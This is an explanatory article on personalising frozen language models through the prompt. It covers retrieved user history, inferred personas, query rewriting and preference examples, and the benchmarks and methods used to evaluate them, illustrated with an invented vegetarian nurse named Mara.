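# Personalising language models through the prompt: user history, persona rewriting and preference examples

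## How a prompt can personalise a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. The reply depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Personalising the model means making its replies suit one user. A developer can train separate weights for that user, or can use a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and change only the prompt. For example, the service can add some of the user's earlier messages or a short description of the user, or it can reword the request before sending it to the model.

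Personalisation is needed because a request seldom contains everything that determines a good answer. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives the example of a software engineer fixing live code and a student new to the same concepts, who could type the same question but need different explanations. A doctor and a patient need different accounts of the same diagnosis, and the same person may want two lines when in a hurry and two pages at other times.

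Ordinary training smooths over these differences. Developers collect judgements from many annotators about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and then tune the language model towards high scores. Gârbacea argues that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the tuned model will lean towards directness for everybody. The percentages are illustrative. A user who wants caveats can still ask for them, but has to do so every time. With personalisation through the prompt, a system makes that request on the user's behalf.

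### The general form

Let x be the request and P the user history: the stored records of one user, such as past requests, conversations, texts and choices. A system combines the two into a prompt f(x, P), and the frozen model M produces the answer y from it:

y = M(f(x, P))

Without personalisation, the output is y = M(x). M is the same for everyone, so if two users send the same request and get different answers, the difference comes from f and P, or from randomness in how the model picks words.

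The crudest f pastes the whole of P in front of x. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, gave two reasons against it: user histories often exceed the length that a model accepts, and long prompts are expensive to process even where they fit. Their version of f has three steps. It turns the request into a search query, retrieves the k records in P that best match the query, and joins those records to the request:

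f(x, P) = join(x, retrieve(query(x), P, k))

With k = 2 and a request about cooking, the retrieval step might pick two old messages about food out of several thousand.

Personal information can also shape the search query, the choice of documents and the final answer in systems that look up outside documents before answering, according to *A Survey of Personalization* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025). This information may be facts the user has stated (age, location), behaviour such as clicks and purchases, or the user's own writing, such as emails and reviews.

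All of this relies on in-context learning, which Tan and Jiang (2023), in *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe as a model producing the expected output from instructions or a few demonstrations in its input, with no additional training. Because the model isn't trained on the text about the user, the system has to put that text into the prompt again for the next conversation.

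### One request, four prompts

Take an invented user, Mara, a vegetarian nurse who likes short answers. She types:

> Any dinner ideas for Friday? My colleagues are coming over.

A model that receives only these words has no information indicating that it should leave out the roast chicken, and may well produce a page of recipes. A prompt can supply the missing information about the user in several ways.

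History-augmented prompting adds some of Mara's past records, usually after a search for relevant ones:

> Earlier messages from this user:
>
> "I don't eat meat or fish. What can I do with a tin of chickpeas?"
>
> "Too long. Just give me the list."
>
> "Can I swap my Friday night shift with someone on another ward?"
>
> Current request: Any dinner ideas for Friday? My colleagues are coming over.

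When the prompt contains raw messages, the model has to identify which ones are relevant. The message about the night shift doesn't help with dinner, but it was included because it shares the word "Friday" with the request, the kind of match a keyword search makes.

A user persona, also called a profile, is a short written description of the user's traits and preferences. The user can write it, or a system can infer it from the history:

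> About the user: Mara is a nurse. She is vegetarian and prefers short answers.
>
> Current request: Any dinner ideas for Friday? My colleagues are coming over.

This is shorter, and Mara can read and correct it. But its author had to choose what to keep before knowing what she would ask. The author also turned her complaint about one long answer into a general preference for short ones, which she may or may not have.

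Query rewriting changes the request itself, or the personal context sent with it, before the answering model or search engine receives it:

> Suggest five vegetarian main courses for a Friday dinner with guests from work. Names only, one per line.

Now the answering model receives nothing about Mara. The rewriter, often another language model, has already decided that the guests will eat vegetarian food, that she wants main courses and that five is enough. If one of those guesses is wrong, the answering model cannot detect the error.

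Preference pairs are two answers to one request, marked to show which of them the user preferred. In a real prompt both answers would appear in full; here one of them is cut down:

> For the question "What can I take for lunch on a long shift?", this user preferred "Bean wrap or lentil salad" to "Chicken wrap or tuna salad".
>
> For the question "How long do I boil an egg?", this user preferred "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" to a four-paragraph guide to boiling eggs.
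>
> Current request: Any dinner ideas for Friday? My colleagues are coming over.

The word "vegetarian" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer the preference from the examples. This is called in-context preference learning. These two pairs make it easy because the lunch answers differ only in the food and the egg answers differ mainly in length. In real choices, the answers often differ in several ways at once. If Mara had picked a short bean recipe over a long chicken one, the pair would not show whether she minded the chicken or the length.

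When a model writes on a user's behalf, the prompt can also include examples of her own writing. A few of her old invitations would show the model how she might word a new one to her colleagues.

A user persona describes the reader, as in "The user is a nurse". A model role is a character or profession that the model is to adopt, whoever the reader is, as in "You are an experienced nurse". The two are easy to confuse because both tend to appear at the top of a prompt and people call both "personas". Li and colleagues list research on the user's profile and research on the agent's role under separate headings, with another heading for work that joins the two. An experiment on whether "You are a doctor" makes a model more accurate reveals little about what happens when the prompt describes the user as a doctor.

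### Training weights for each user instead

Per-user training changes the model and can leave the prompt as it is, so Mara gets her own version of M. Salemi and colleagues decided against this because training takes a lot of computing, and a service with millions or billions of users would have to store and run a model for each. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, likewise call fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) the "more heavyweight intervention".

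Researchers have since reduced the resources needed by training only a small add-on for each person and sharing the rest of the model. But the method still needs extensive records from each user, so *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) tested it on the 100 users with the longest histories in its dataset. A new user has no records, but can type a one-line persona immediately.

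Access is another obstacle. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer sells their use without releasing the weights. Unless the developer also offers training as a service, an outside company can change only the model's input or output. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) rewrites a closed model's answer after it is generated.

One drawback of prompts is that the system must process the added text with every request, whereas training is done in advance. Gârbacea adds that prompts steer surface behaviour more easily than the underlying reasoning, and that limits on prompt length force systems to summarise a user's history and lose detail. Gârbacea also notes that the length problem is shrinking as models accept longer prompts. The paper recommends using prompts for the immediate context and training for preferences that stay stable over years.

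### How researchers test personalisation

Much of the testing goes back to LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues released in 2023. Its seven tasks use records of real people, and the correct answer is what the person actually did.

| Task | What the model must produce | User history | Origin of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers an author will cite | The author's own papers | Citation Network Dataset |
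| Movie tagging | One of 15 tags for a film | Films the user has tagged | MovieLens |
| Product rating | One to five stars, given the review text | Earlier reviews and ratings | Amazon |
| News headline | A headline for an article | The journalist's earlier articles and headlines | Huffington Post |
| Scholarly title | A title for an abstract | The author's earlier abstracts and titles | Citation Network Dataset |
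| Email subject | A subject line for an email | Earlier emails and subject lines | Avocado, a private email collection |
| Tweet paraphrase | A given tweet in the user's style | Earlier tweets | Sentiment140 |

The benchmark divides this data in two ways. A split by user puts different people in the training and test data, which shows how well a method works for new users. A split by time uses each person's older records as history and the most recent ones as the test. In the first experiments, adding retrieved records to the prompt improved results by 12.2% on average for an off-the-shelf model with frozen weights, and by 23.5% for models fine-tuned on the tasks.

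LaMP is still in use. *Less Is Personal* (2026) ran six of LaMP's tasks on a frozen Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) used the same six, leaving out the email task, whose data is private. Scores are hard to compare across papers. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* reports results on the validation sets because the organisers have not released the test answers, while the 2024 work on per-user training looked only at the most active users.

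The bigger limitation is that none of the seven tasks closely resembles Mara's request. Each requires only a label or a line or two of text. *LaMP-QA*, a later benchmark, requires long answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. There is no single correct text to compare these answers with, so researchers rely on three kinds of measure to score them.

Word overlap compares the model's text with what the user really wrote. LaMP uses two versions of a score named ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the texts share, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Suppose Mara headed her invitation "Dinner at mine on Friday" and the model proposed "Friday dinner at my place". Each has five words and they share three, so ROUGE-1 is 0.6. Only "dinner at" keeps its order, so ROUGE-L is 0.4. Mara might have been happy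 with either line, which is the weakness of the measure: it rewards imitation and gives little credit to a good alternative. (For tasks with a fixed answer, such as star ratings, LaMP uses accuracy or the average error instead.)

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. It might be given Mara's persona, her request and two candidate menus, and asked to pick the menu that suits her better. This works for open questions and is cheap enough to run thousands of times. But the judge's only information about Mara is the text in its prompt. If she started eating fish last month and the persona hasn't been updated, the judge will favour the menu that fits the old persona. *LaMP-QA* therefore compared how well several automatic grading methods agreed with human preferences.

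Human choice means showing people the answers and asking which they prefer. It is slow and expensive, and it is most informative when the person choosing is the user, since a hired rater who imagines being Mara has to guess her preferences, much as the LLM judge does. The evidence for personalisation also looks weakest on this measure, because users do not consistently prefer the personalised answer.

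### Memory and custom instructions in current assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all combine several of these methods. The simplest is a persona that users write themselves. ChatGPT has custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Claude has an account-wide field for the same purpose. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, instructions for a single project can also define roles for Claude to adopt, so Claude supports both a user persona and a model role.

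Memory, a feature that stores facts about the user and adds them to later prompts, has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its history in ChatGPT. In April 2024 the company introduced saved memories, a list of separate facts that ChatGPT wrote down during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later it added a background process that compiles memories from past chats. OpenAI announced a new version on 4 June 2026 (date from Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). This version bases memory on that process and gives users a summary they can read and correct, which is close to a persona inferred from history.

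Claude's memory used to be a synthesis of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours. It now consists of individual topics that Claude saves during the chat and that the user can edit one by one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. A user who opts in can, for example, have Claude take a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes, as described in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google added a memory summary to Gemini in November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

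The assistants also use the records themselves. On paid plans, Claude can search a user's old conversations and bring relevant passages into the current one, which is history-augmented prompting. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and Google lets Gemini use past chats together with Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search activity. ChatGPT also rewrites queries for web search, and OpenAI gives the example of using dietary preferences to refine a search for a restaurant. Claude can use writing samples, since users can create a custom style by uploading documents, according to Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*. Neither OpenAI's memory page nor Anthropic's mentions anything like the prompt with preference pairs.

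In each case, the system has to decide whether to use the stored information in its answer. According to OpenAI's page, ChatGPT looks for context only when it is likely to improve a response, and Google describes a similar check in Gemini. OpenAI tests its new memory partly by checking whether a vegetarian who asks for meal-prep suggestions gets vegetarian options. That would cover Mara cooking for herself. Cooking for her colleagues on Friday is a harder case, because they may eat meat and she has not mentioned what she wants to serve them.

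## Putting a user's past records in the prompt

Before a system adds a user's past records to the prompt, it has to search for relevant ones. The search query is usually the request without its fixed instructions. For example, every request in LaMP's headline task opens with the same instruction to generate a headline, so the system searches with only the article.

Two common ways to search the records are keyword search and dense retrieval. BM25, a keyword method, ranks records by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For Mara's dinner request, a keyword search finds the night-shift message but misses "I don't eat meat or fish", which shares no words with the request. A dense retriever such as Contriever turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so it can match "dinner" with "eat".

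Most systems then put the best match first and fit the records into a template. The template in *Less Is Personal* labels the parts of each record (the situation, what the user did, the date) and includes an instruction to use the history only when it is useful. The search adds little delay. In that paper's timings, retrieving five records with Contriever took 17 milliseconds and generation took 362.

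### Whose records help, and which part of them

Added records can improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the user. A model can learn what a headline should look like from a few old ones, whoever wrote them. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, tried to separate this effect from personalisation on six LaMP tasks. They added one record to each prompt, drawn from either the user's own history or a pool of all users' records, and chosen either at random or as the closest match to the request. They tested each combination.

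Close matches from the mixed pool, which included other people's records, improved film tagging and scholarly titles but gave worse results than using no records on the other four tasks. Even randomly chosen records from the user's own history worked better than these matches on most tasks. The closest matches from the user's own history gave the best results on almost every task.

These experiments used small models that are now far out of date. Most ran on Flan-T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on each task. They repeated the comparison on a frozen Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The pattern was similar, but the gains were smaller, and on tweets even the user's own records did not help.

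A LaMP record usually has an input, such as an article, and an output, such as the headline the journalist gave it. Wu and colleagues also combined inputs and outputs from different sources, so that a prompt might attach a journalist's real headline to someone else's article. Better outputs raised performance markedly, but improving the inputs hardly helped. Correct pairing often made no difference. On scholarly titles, correctly paired records picked at random from the author's own papers gave a ROUGE score of 0.421, while titles picked the same way but attached to the wrong abstracts gave 0.428.

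Leaving out the inputs altogether also worked. With outputs only, the F1 score (an accuracy measure) for film tagging rose from 0.571 to 0.626, and ROUGE-1 for headlines rose from 0.182 to 0.188. Some of this improvement came from fitting more examples into the prompt, since the fine-tuned model accepted only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropping the articles left room for many more headlines. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so that advantage has mostly gone.

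Product ratings were the exception, as predictions got worse when Wu and colleagues removed either the reviews or the stars from a user's history. A headline shows a journalist's style by itself, and a film tag is a word with a meaning, but a "4" means little without its review. From the ratings 4, 5, 2 and 4 alone, a model can infer that a user is fairly generous, but not whether "does the job" is this user's phrase for three stars or for five. That requires each review to be paired with its own rating.

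The order of the records also mattered. With the most relevant tenth of a user's records in the prompt, ROUGE-1 for headlines was 0.161 when the best match came first and 0.152 when it came last. Putting the best matches first also worked better for ratings, scholarly titles and tweets, by smaller margins. Results for citations and film tags were slightly better with the best matches in the middle. Wu and colleagues conclude that records near the start of the prompt have more effect. Truncation could explain part of this effect, because a tenth of the average journalist's history is nearly 30 records, more than 512 tokens can hold. If the software cut the excess from the end, putting the best matches last would have removed them.

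### How many records to add

With a fixed k, the system adds the same number of records whether or not the request needs them. *Less Is Personal* measured the effect on a frozen Qwen3.5-9B, using Contriever to retrieve the records. In the table, quality is an index that averages the six LaMP tasks, and harm is the share of cases where the result was worse than with no history.

| Records added | Quality | Extra tokens | Harm |
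|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Average quality peaks at five records, but with that many, the history makes almost a quarter of the results worse. The best number also depends on the task. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried one, two and four records with Llama-3.1-8B. Two worked best for product ratings, and four for film tags and scholarly titles.

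*Less Is Personal* proposes ENOUGH, a method that looks for the smallest useful set of records for each request. Contriever supplies up to 20 candidates. A small network, the controller, starts with an empty list and adds one candidate at a time until it stops or reaches the limit of ten. If it stops immediately, the prompt contains no history. The frozen model runs only once, after the controller has finished.

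Let S be the ordered list of chosen records and y the answer the user gave. Usefulness is defined using ℓ(S), the average log-probability per token that the frozen model assigns to y when S is in the prompt. The closer ℓ(S) is to zero, the more likely the model was to produce y.

The gain over no history is

g(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅)

where ∅ is the empty list. A high g(S) does not show that the records were useful because they came from this user, so the second quantity, p(S), compares them with other people's. For each record in S, the method measures how much the record adds to ℓ. It then substitutes records from other users and measures how much those add. The substitutes match the original in subject, relevance to the request, length and, where available, date. The matching ignores what the person did, since that is where users differ. The user-specific gain is what the original adds minus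 what the substitutes add on average, with any negative contribution counted as zero. p(S) averages this over all the records in S, and it is zero whenever S as a whole does worse than no history.

The third quantity, c(S), is the number of extra tokens divided by a fixed budget. After rescaling g and p so that tasks are comparable, the method looks for the list with the highest

J(S) = g(S) + 0.4 p(S) − 0.1 c(S)

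Suppose y is the heading Mara wrote on her invitation, and ℓ is −2.0 with no history. Adding one of her old invitations to the prompt raises ℓ to −1.5, so g is 0.5. Adding a similar invitation by another nurse instead raises ℓ to −1.6, a gain of 0.4. The user-specific gain is therefore only 0.1, and most of the benefit came from seeing an invitation, whoever wrote it.

When Mara makes a new request, y doesn't exist yet, so ENOUGH calculates the three quantities on past cases and trains the controller to predict them from the request and the candidates. This suits LaMP, where each case has a known answer, but a chat service seldom has one for a request like dinner ideas and would need another training signal.

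ENOUGH beat eight other retrieval methods on all six tasks, with both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the margins were small. With Qwen, it reached 68.6% on citations, against 67.1% for the next-best method, and 53.9% on film tags, against 52.1%. The difference in added history was larger, at an average of 510 tokens against 905 for PURPLE, the next-best method overall. Its harm rate was 15.0%, compared with 23.2% for retrieving a fixed five records. Annotators who could see the users' histories, but were not the users themselves, preferred its headlines and tweets to PURPLE's in 58.7% of comparisons, with just under a quarter tied.

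The paper also tested how much of the benefit depended on the records being the user's own. Users' own records gave an average gain of 0.041 per token, and matched records from other users gave 0.024, more than half as much. This result is more favourable to other people's records than the 2024 one, perhaps because the matching was much closer and left out records with no good match. When the experimenters attached users' actions to the wrong situations, the gain fell to 0.018, so correct pairs did matter on average for this newer model, contrary to what Wu and colleagues found on most of the tasks they examined.

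In an audit, the controller stopped too early in 8.8% of cases and too late in 10.7%. But when the experimenters made it add three more records after it had stopped, the additions made the result worse in 35.9% of cases and were worth including in only 9.9%.

### Giving the model the whole history

Since models now accept very long prompts, a service could include all of a user's records instead of searching for the relevant ones. The model would then have to find the one relevant remark among months of unrelated conversation.

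In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the PrefEval benchmark to test this. A user states a preference, talks about other things and then asks a question whose usual answer would conflict with that preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways, and the unrelated talk in between comes from real conversations with chatbots. An LLM judge checks whether the answer respects the preference.

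After ten turns of conversation (about 3,000 tokens), most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence before the question, reminding the model to consider what the user had said. The table gives the results for the strongest models they tested, on restaurant recommendations only.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
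|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The results with the reminder show two separate problems, failing to use a preference unprompted and failing to find it. At ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could find the preference but did not use it unless reminded. At 300 turns, about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped. Only the first problem remained for o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. When reminded, some weaker models invented preferences or refused to answer because they could not find any.

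Retrieving the five exchanges most similar to the question and giving them to the model worked best for most of the models in the main comparison. Retrieval suits this task because the user has stated the preference and the question is about the same subject.

The models in PrefEval date from 2024 or earlier, but *Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) also reports a decline in newer ones. In this test, the model reads generated background about an invented person, followed by a vague request, and chooses which of five fuller versions of the request suits that person. Each wrong version has a single flaw, such as a missing requirement or an invented detail. As the background grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 58.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 70.1% to 52.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 66.4% to 49.0% for GPT-5.2.

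The fall is too large to be noise, although scores don't drop steadily as length increases. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 57.0% at 32,000 tokens and 63.6% at 64,000. The longest settings have only 156 cases each, so any one figure there could be off by about eight points either way. Length isn't the only difficulty, since Qwen3-235B, which wrote the background texts, chose the intended answer only 48.4% of the time at 1,000 tokens.

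Gu explains the decline by the way language models combine information. In a mechanism called attention, the model gives every token i in the prompt a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while the prompt grows, their combined weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the prompt's length. Suppose ten tokens express the preference, and exp(s) is 20 for each of them and 1 for every other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the ten receive 200/1,190 of the weight, or about 17%. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, they receive about 0.2%.

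The proof assumes that scores do not change as the prompt gets longer. It also covers only one attention calculation, whereas a real model performs many in succession and can learn to give relevant tokens far higher scores. In the example, raising the relevant tokens' scores enough to multiply exp(s) by 100 would recover the lost weight. Even at 103,000 tokens, o1-preview reached 98%, so dilution does not have to ruin the answer, at least when the user has stated the preference and a reminder points to it.

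### Preferences that have changed

A long history can include preferences that the user no longer has. This may not be a problem if the user announces the change. When Zhao and colleagues put two conflicting preferences into one conversation, the model followed the later one more often than it did when that preference appeared alone. But users don't always announce a change. Suppose Mara once asked for meals she could cook in ten minutes before a night shift, and later mentioned that she had left the ward for an office job. She may now have more time to cook, even though she never said so.

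*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations averaging about 163,000 tokens. Life events change some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the events without stating the new preferences. One user, a restaurant owner, at first likes encouragement in the form of stories, but prefers step-by-step plans after a series of events that includes a fire at the restaurant and a national award. The night before a radio debate, the owner asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and a story that fits the old preference.

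To find out how often events change real preferences, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they expected and rated six preferences it might affect, before and after. For 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most participants were young and worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rate may differ in other groups.

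The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 models did worse on questions about changed preferences than on those about unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. Their wrong answers matched the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Outdated preferences therefore account for only a small part of the benchmark's difficulty.

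On the questions about changed preferences, every retrieval method lowered the accuracy of all five models in this comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history, 42.2% with ten turns chosen by BM25, and about 40% with either of two dense retrievers.

The conversation about the life event rarely resembles the later question. BM25 found that conversation for 18.5% of the questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size. In Mara's case, a search for dinner ideas is likely to bring up the old request for ten-minute meals and miss the message about the office job. The prompt then contains the outdated preference but not the evidence against it. When the prompt contained retrieved turns, 37% to 47% of wrong answers matched the old preference.

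A further test on 200 questions shows that a better search would not be enough. Li and colleagues used their records of each simulated life to pick out the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens, and gave only those to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. Replacing the relevant conversations with the model's own notes on them lowered both scores further.

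These results also update the findings on length. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% is higher than any of the 25 earlier models scored on the full benchmark, and neither of the two newer models did better without the irrelevant conversations. Irrelevant text, which hurt the models in PrefEval and in Gu's experiments, was no longer the main obstacle for these two on this task. They had trouble working out what the event implied. Human annotators usually could work it out. When shown the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three picked the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions.

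Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. A paraphrase that avoided the wording of the new preference raised accuracy nearly as much, so the models were not just matching words. An assistant could get such a sentence by asking the user. When Mara mentions the office job, it could ask whether she still wants ten-minute meals. Her answer would become a record that a later search for dinner ideas could find.

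## Writing a persona from a user's history

Instead of searching a user's records for every request, a system can have a language model read them in advance and write a user persona. The persona p then takes the place of the history in the prompt:

y = M(join(x, p))

The most obvious advantage of a persona is that it is shorter than the user's history. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, measured what such a summary loses. They used 180 questions from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of simulated users with generated conversations. Each question has a request and four possible replies, one of which suits the user. GPT-5.6-terra summarised each history under three headings (preferences, background and concerns) without seeing the request. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 then chose among the replies, given different amounts of information about the user.

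| Information about the user | Average characters | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Short summary | 2,113 | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Longer summary | 8,649 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Sentences retrieved for the request | 7,331 | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Full history | 156,594 | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 1,780 | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The longer summary worked about as well as the full history, at about 5% of the length. With 180 questions, the differences between that summary, the retrieved sentences and the full history are too small to rank them.

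The last row shows how much better a short text can be if it contains the right information, which summaries can leave out. One simulated user talked mostly about art but also mentioned preferring modern skincare to traditional remedies. The summary described the user's artistic interests but not this preference, so both models chose the wrong reply to a question about fine lines. Both chose the right reply when given the retrieved sentences.

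A summary can also keep a preference and drop a later statement that cancels it. On the 30 questions where the user had asked the assistant to forget something, the longer summaries scored 33.3 points below the full history with both models, and retrieval scored 16.7 points below it. Hayashi and Shin conclude that a service must apply such requests to the stored history itself.

A user can also read a persona and correct it, for instance when the model has inferred a preference wrongly. Such errors are hard to avoid because a user's behaviour usually has more than one explanation.

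### Several personas for the same choices

The standard statistical model of choices between two answers shows why a single choice is ambiguous. It describes each answer by a list of features and each user by a list of weights, one for every feature. If w is the user's weights and d is the difference in features between answers A and B, then

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d))

In the earlier example, Mara picks a short bean recipe over a long chicken one. If we count only two features, meat-free and short, the recipes differ by d = (1, 1). The table gives three sets of weights that explain her choice equally well and shows what each set predicts for a different pair.

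| Weights (meat-free, short) | Short bean recipe over long chicken recipe | Long bean recipe over short chicken recipe |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |

A persona based on her first choice could describe her as a vegetarian, a person in a hurry, or both. Only her choice in the second pair would show which description is right.

Real answers differ in far more than two ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represented each option by 4,096 numbers. To narrow down the possible explanations, they had a language model propose reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. After each choice, participants could see the inferred preferences in plain words and remove or change them.

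In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of further choices, and using people's edits improved the predictions again. Because the edits adjusted a statistical model rather than a persona in a prompt, the study is only indirect evidence that correcting such a persona would help.

Another response is to consider several explanations of the same history. The system in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) writes several personas that could each explain a user's web browsing. It prompts the model to consider whether the opposite of a proposed trait would explain the evidence equally well. It then combines the personas, giving more weight to those with better support, and moves its predictions towards population averages where the evidence is weak.

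### Personas for rejected answers

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, used the ambiguity of such choices to look for minority preferences. They took public datasets in which people had marked one of two answers as better, and asked language models to describe who would prefer each answer, including the rejected one. For example, the rejected answer to a question about where to find legal advice on preventing injuries simply pointed to a government website. The model described a user who likes direct, concise information.

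As a test, GPT-4o read each of these personas and picked the answer such a user would prefer. It picked the intended answer for 91% of the personas written by Llama-3.1-405B, the best of the open models. Personas for rejected answers were only slightly less accurate than those for preferred answers. Three doctoral students rated 80 personas and found both kinds plausible, but expected the ones for rejected answers to describe fewer people.

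The test shows only that a persona could explain a choice. None of this shows that the personas are true of anyone, because the datasets don't record why people chose as they did.

Balepur and colleagues also put inferred personas into prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a prompt containing five worked examples with personas and a persona for the new request with one containing worked examples but no personas. On advice questions, an LLM judge found that answers from the persona prompt fit the persona better in 62.5% of cases and worse in 20.2%. It also preferred their quality. On general assistant dialogues, the fit improved less, and the judge rated quality worse in 46.0% of cases and better in 38.4%.

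The comparison favours the first prompt because the judge measured fit to a persona that the second prompt didn't contain. It mostly shows that the model can follow a persona. These personas also came from preferred answers, which have broader appeal.

Personas from rejected answers were harder for ordinary models to follow. Balepur and colleagues compared a model trained on preferences in the usual way with one whose training data included personas, giving both the same persona in the prompt. The persona-trained model's advantage was larger when the persona came from a rejected answer. A model tuned to majority taste may therefore make poor use of an unusual persona, even an accurate one. In a test with real users, eight students who wrote their own personas also found the persona-trained model more personalised on advice questions, but this improvement required changing the model's weights.

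### From edits to writing samples: CIPHER, PREDICT and PROSE

A text that the user has written or corrected contains more evidence of their preferences than a choice between two answers. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, which learns from a user's changes to a model's drafts. When the user edits a draft substantially, a language model describes a preference that would explain the edits. CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The stored descriptions serve as small personas for different kinds of writing.

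In the main test, GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences included news articles retold for young children and Wikipedia pages summarised in bullet points. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning.

A single persona for all documents worked much less well. When the system inferred one description from all earlier edits, it reduced editing by 14% for emails but increased it by 20% for summaries. Gao and colleagues suggest that a general description can make the model follow a preference that is wrong for the current document. For example, bullet points suit the simulated user's Wikipedia notes but would spoil a children's story.

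CIPHER makes one attempt at explaining each set of edits. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, argued that this tends to produce generic descriptions. PREDICT tries out a description, refines it, splits it into components and discards those that the user's other examples don't support. The same team then developed PROSE, described by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. It learns from texts that the user wrote without a model's draft, in three steps:

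1. PROSE retrieves up to three relevant writing samples and merges the preferences that it inferred from them into one description.
2. The model uses this description to do a writing task that the user has already done. It compares its text with the user's, revises the description to reduce the differences and writes again. It stops when the texts match, the description no longer changes or it reaches a limit of five refinement steps.
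3. The model splits the descriptions into components, such as "use emojis". It scores each component against the relevant samples, from −2 if they clearly contradict it to +2 if they clearly confirm it, and removes components with a low average.

Suppose Mara's invitation reads "Dinner at mine on Friday. Seven o'clock. Bring nothing." A first description might be "short and informal". From that, the model could write "Hey everyone! Dinner at mine on Friday at seven!", which fits this description but doesn't sound like her. Comparing the two invitations would show that she uses no greeting or exclamation marks, which would be added to the description. The comparison might also add that she tells guests to bring nothing, a detail the third step should remove if her other invitations don't include it.

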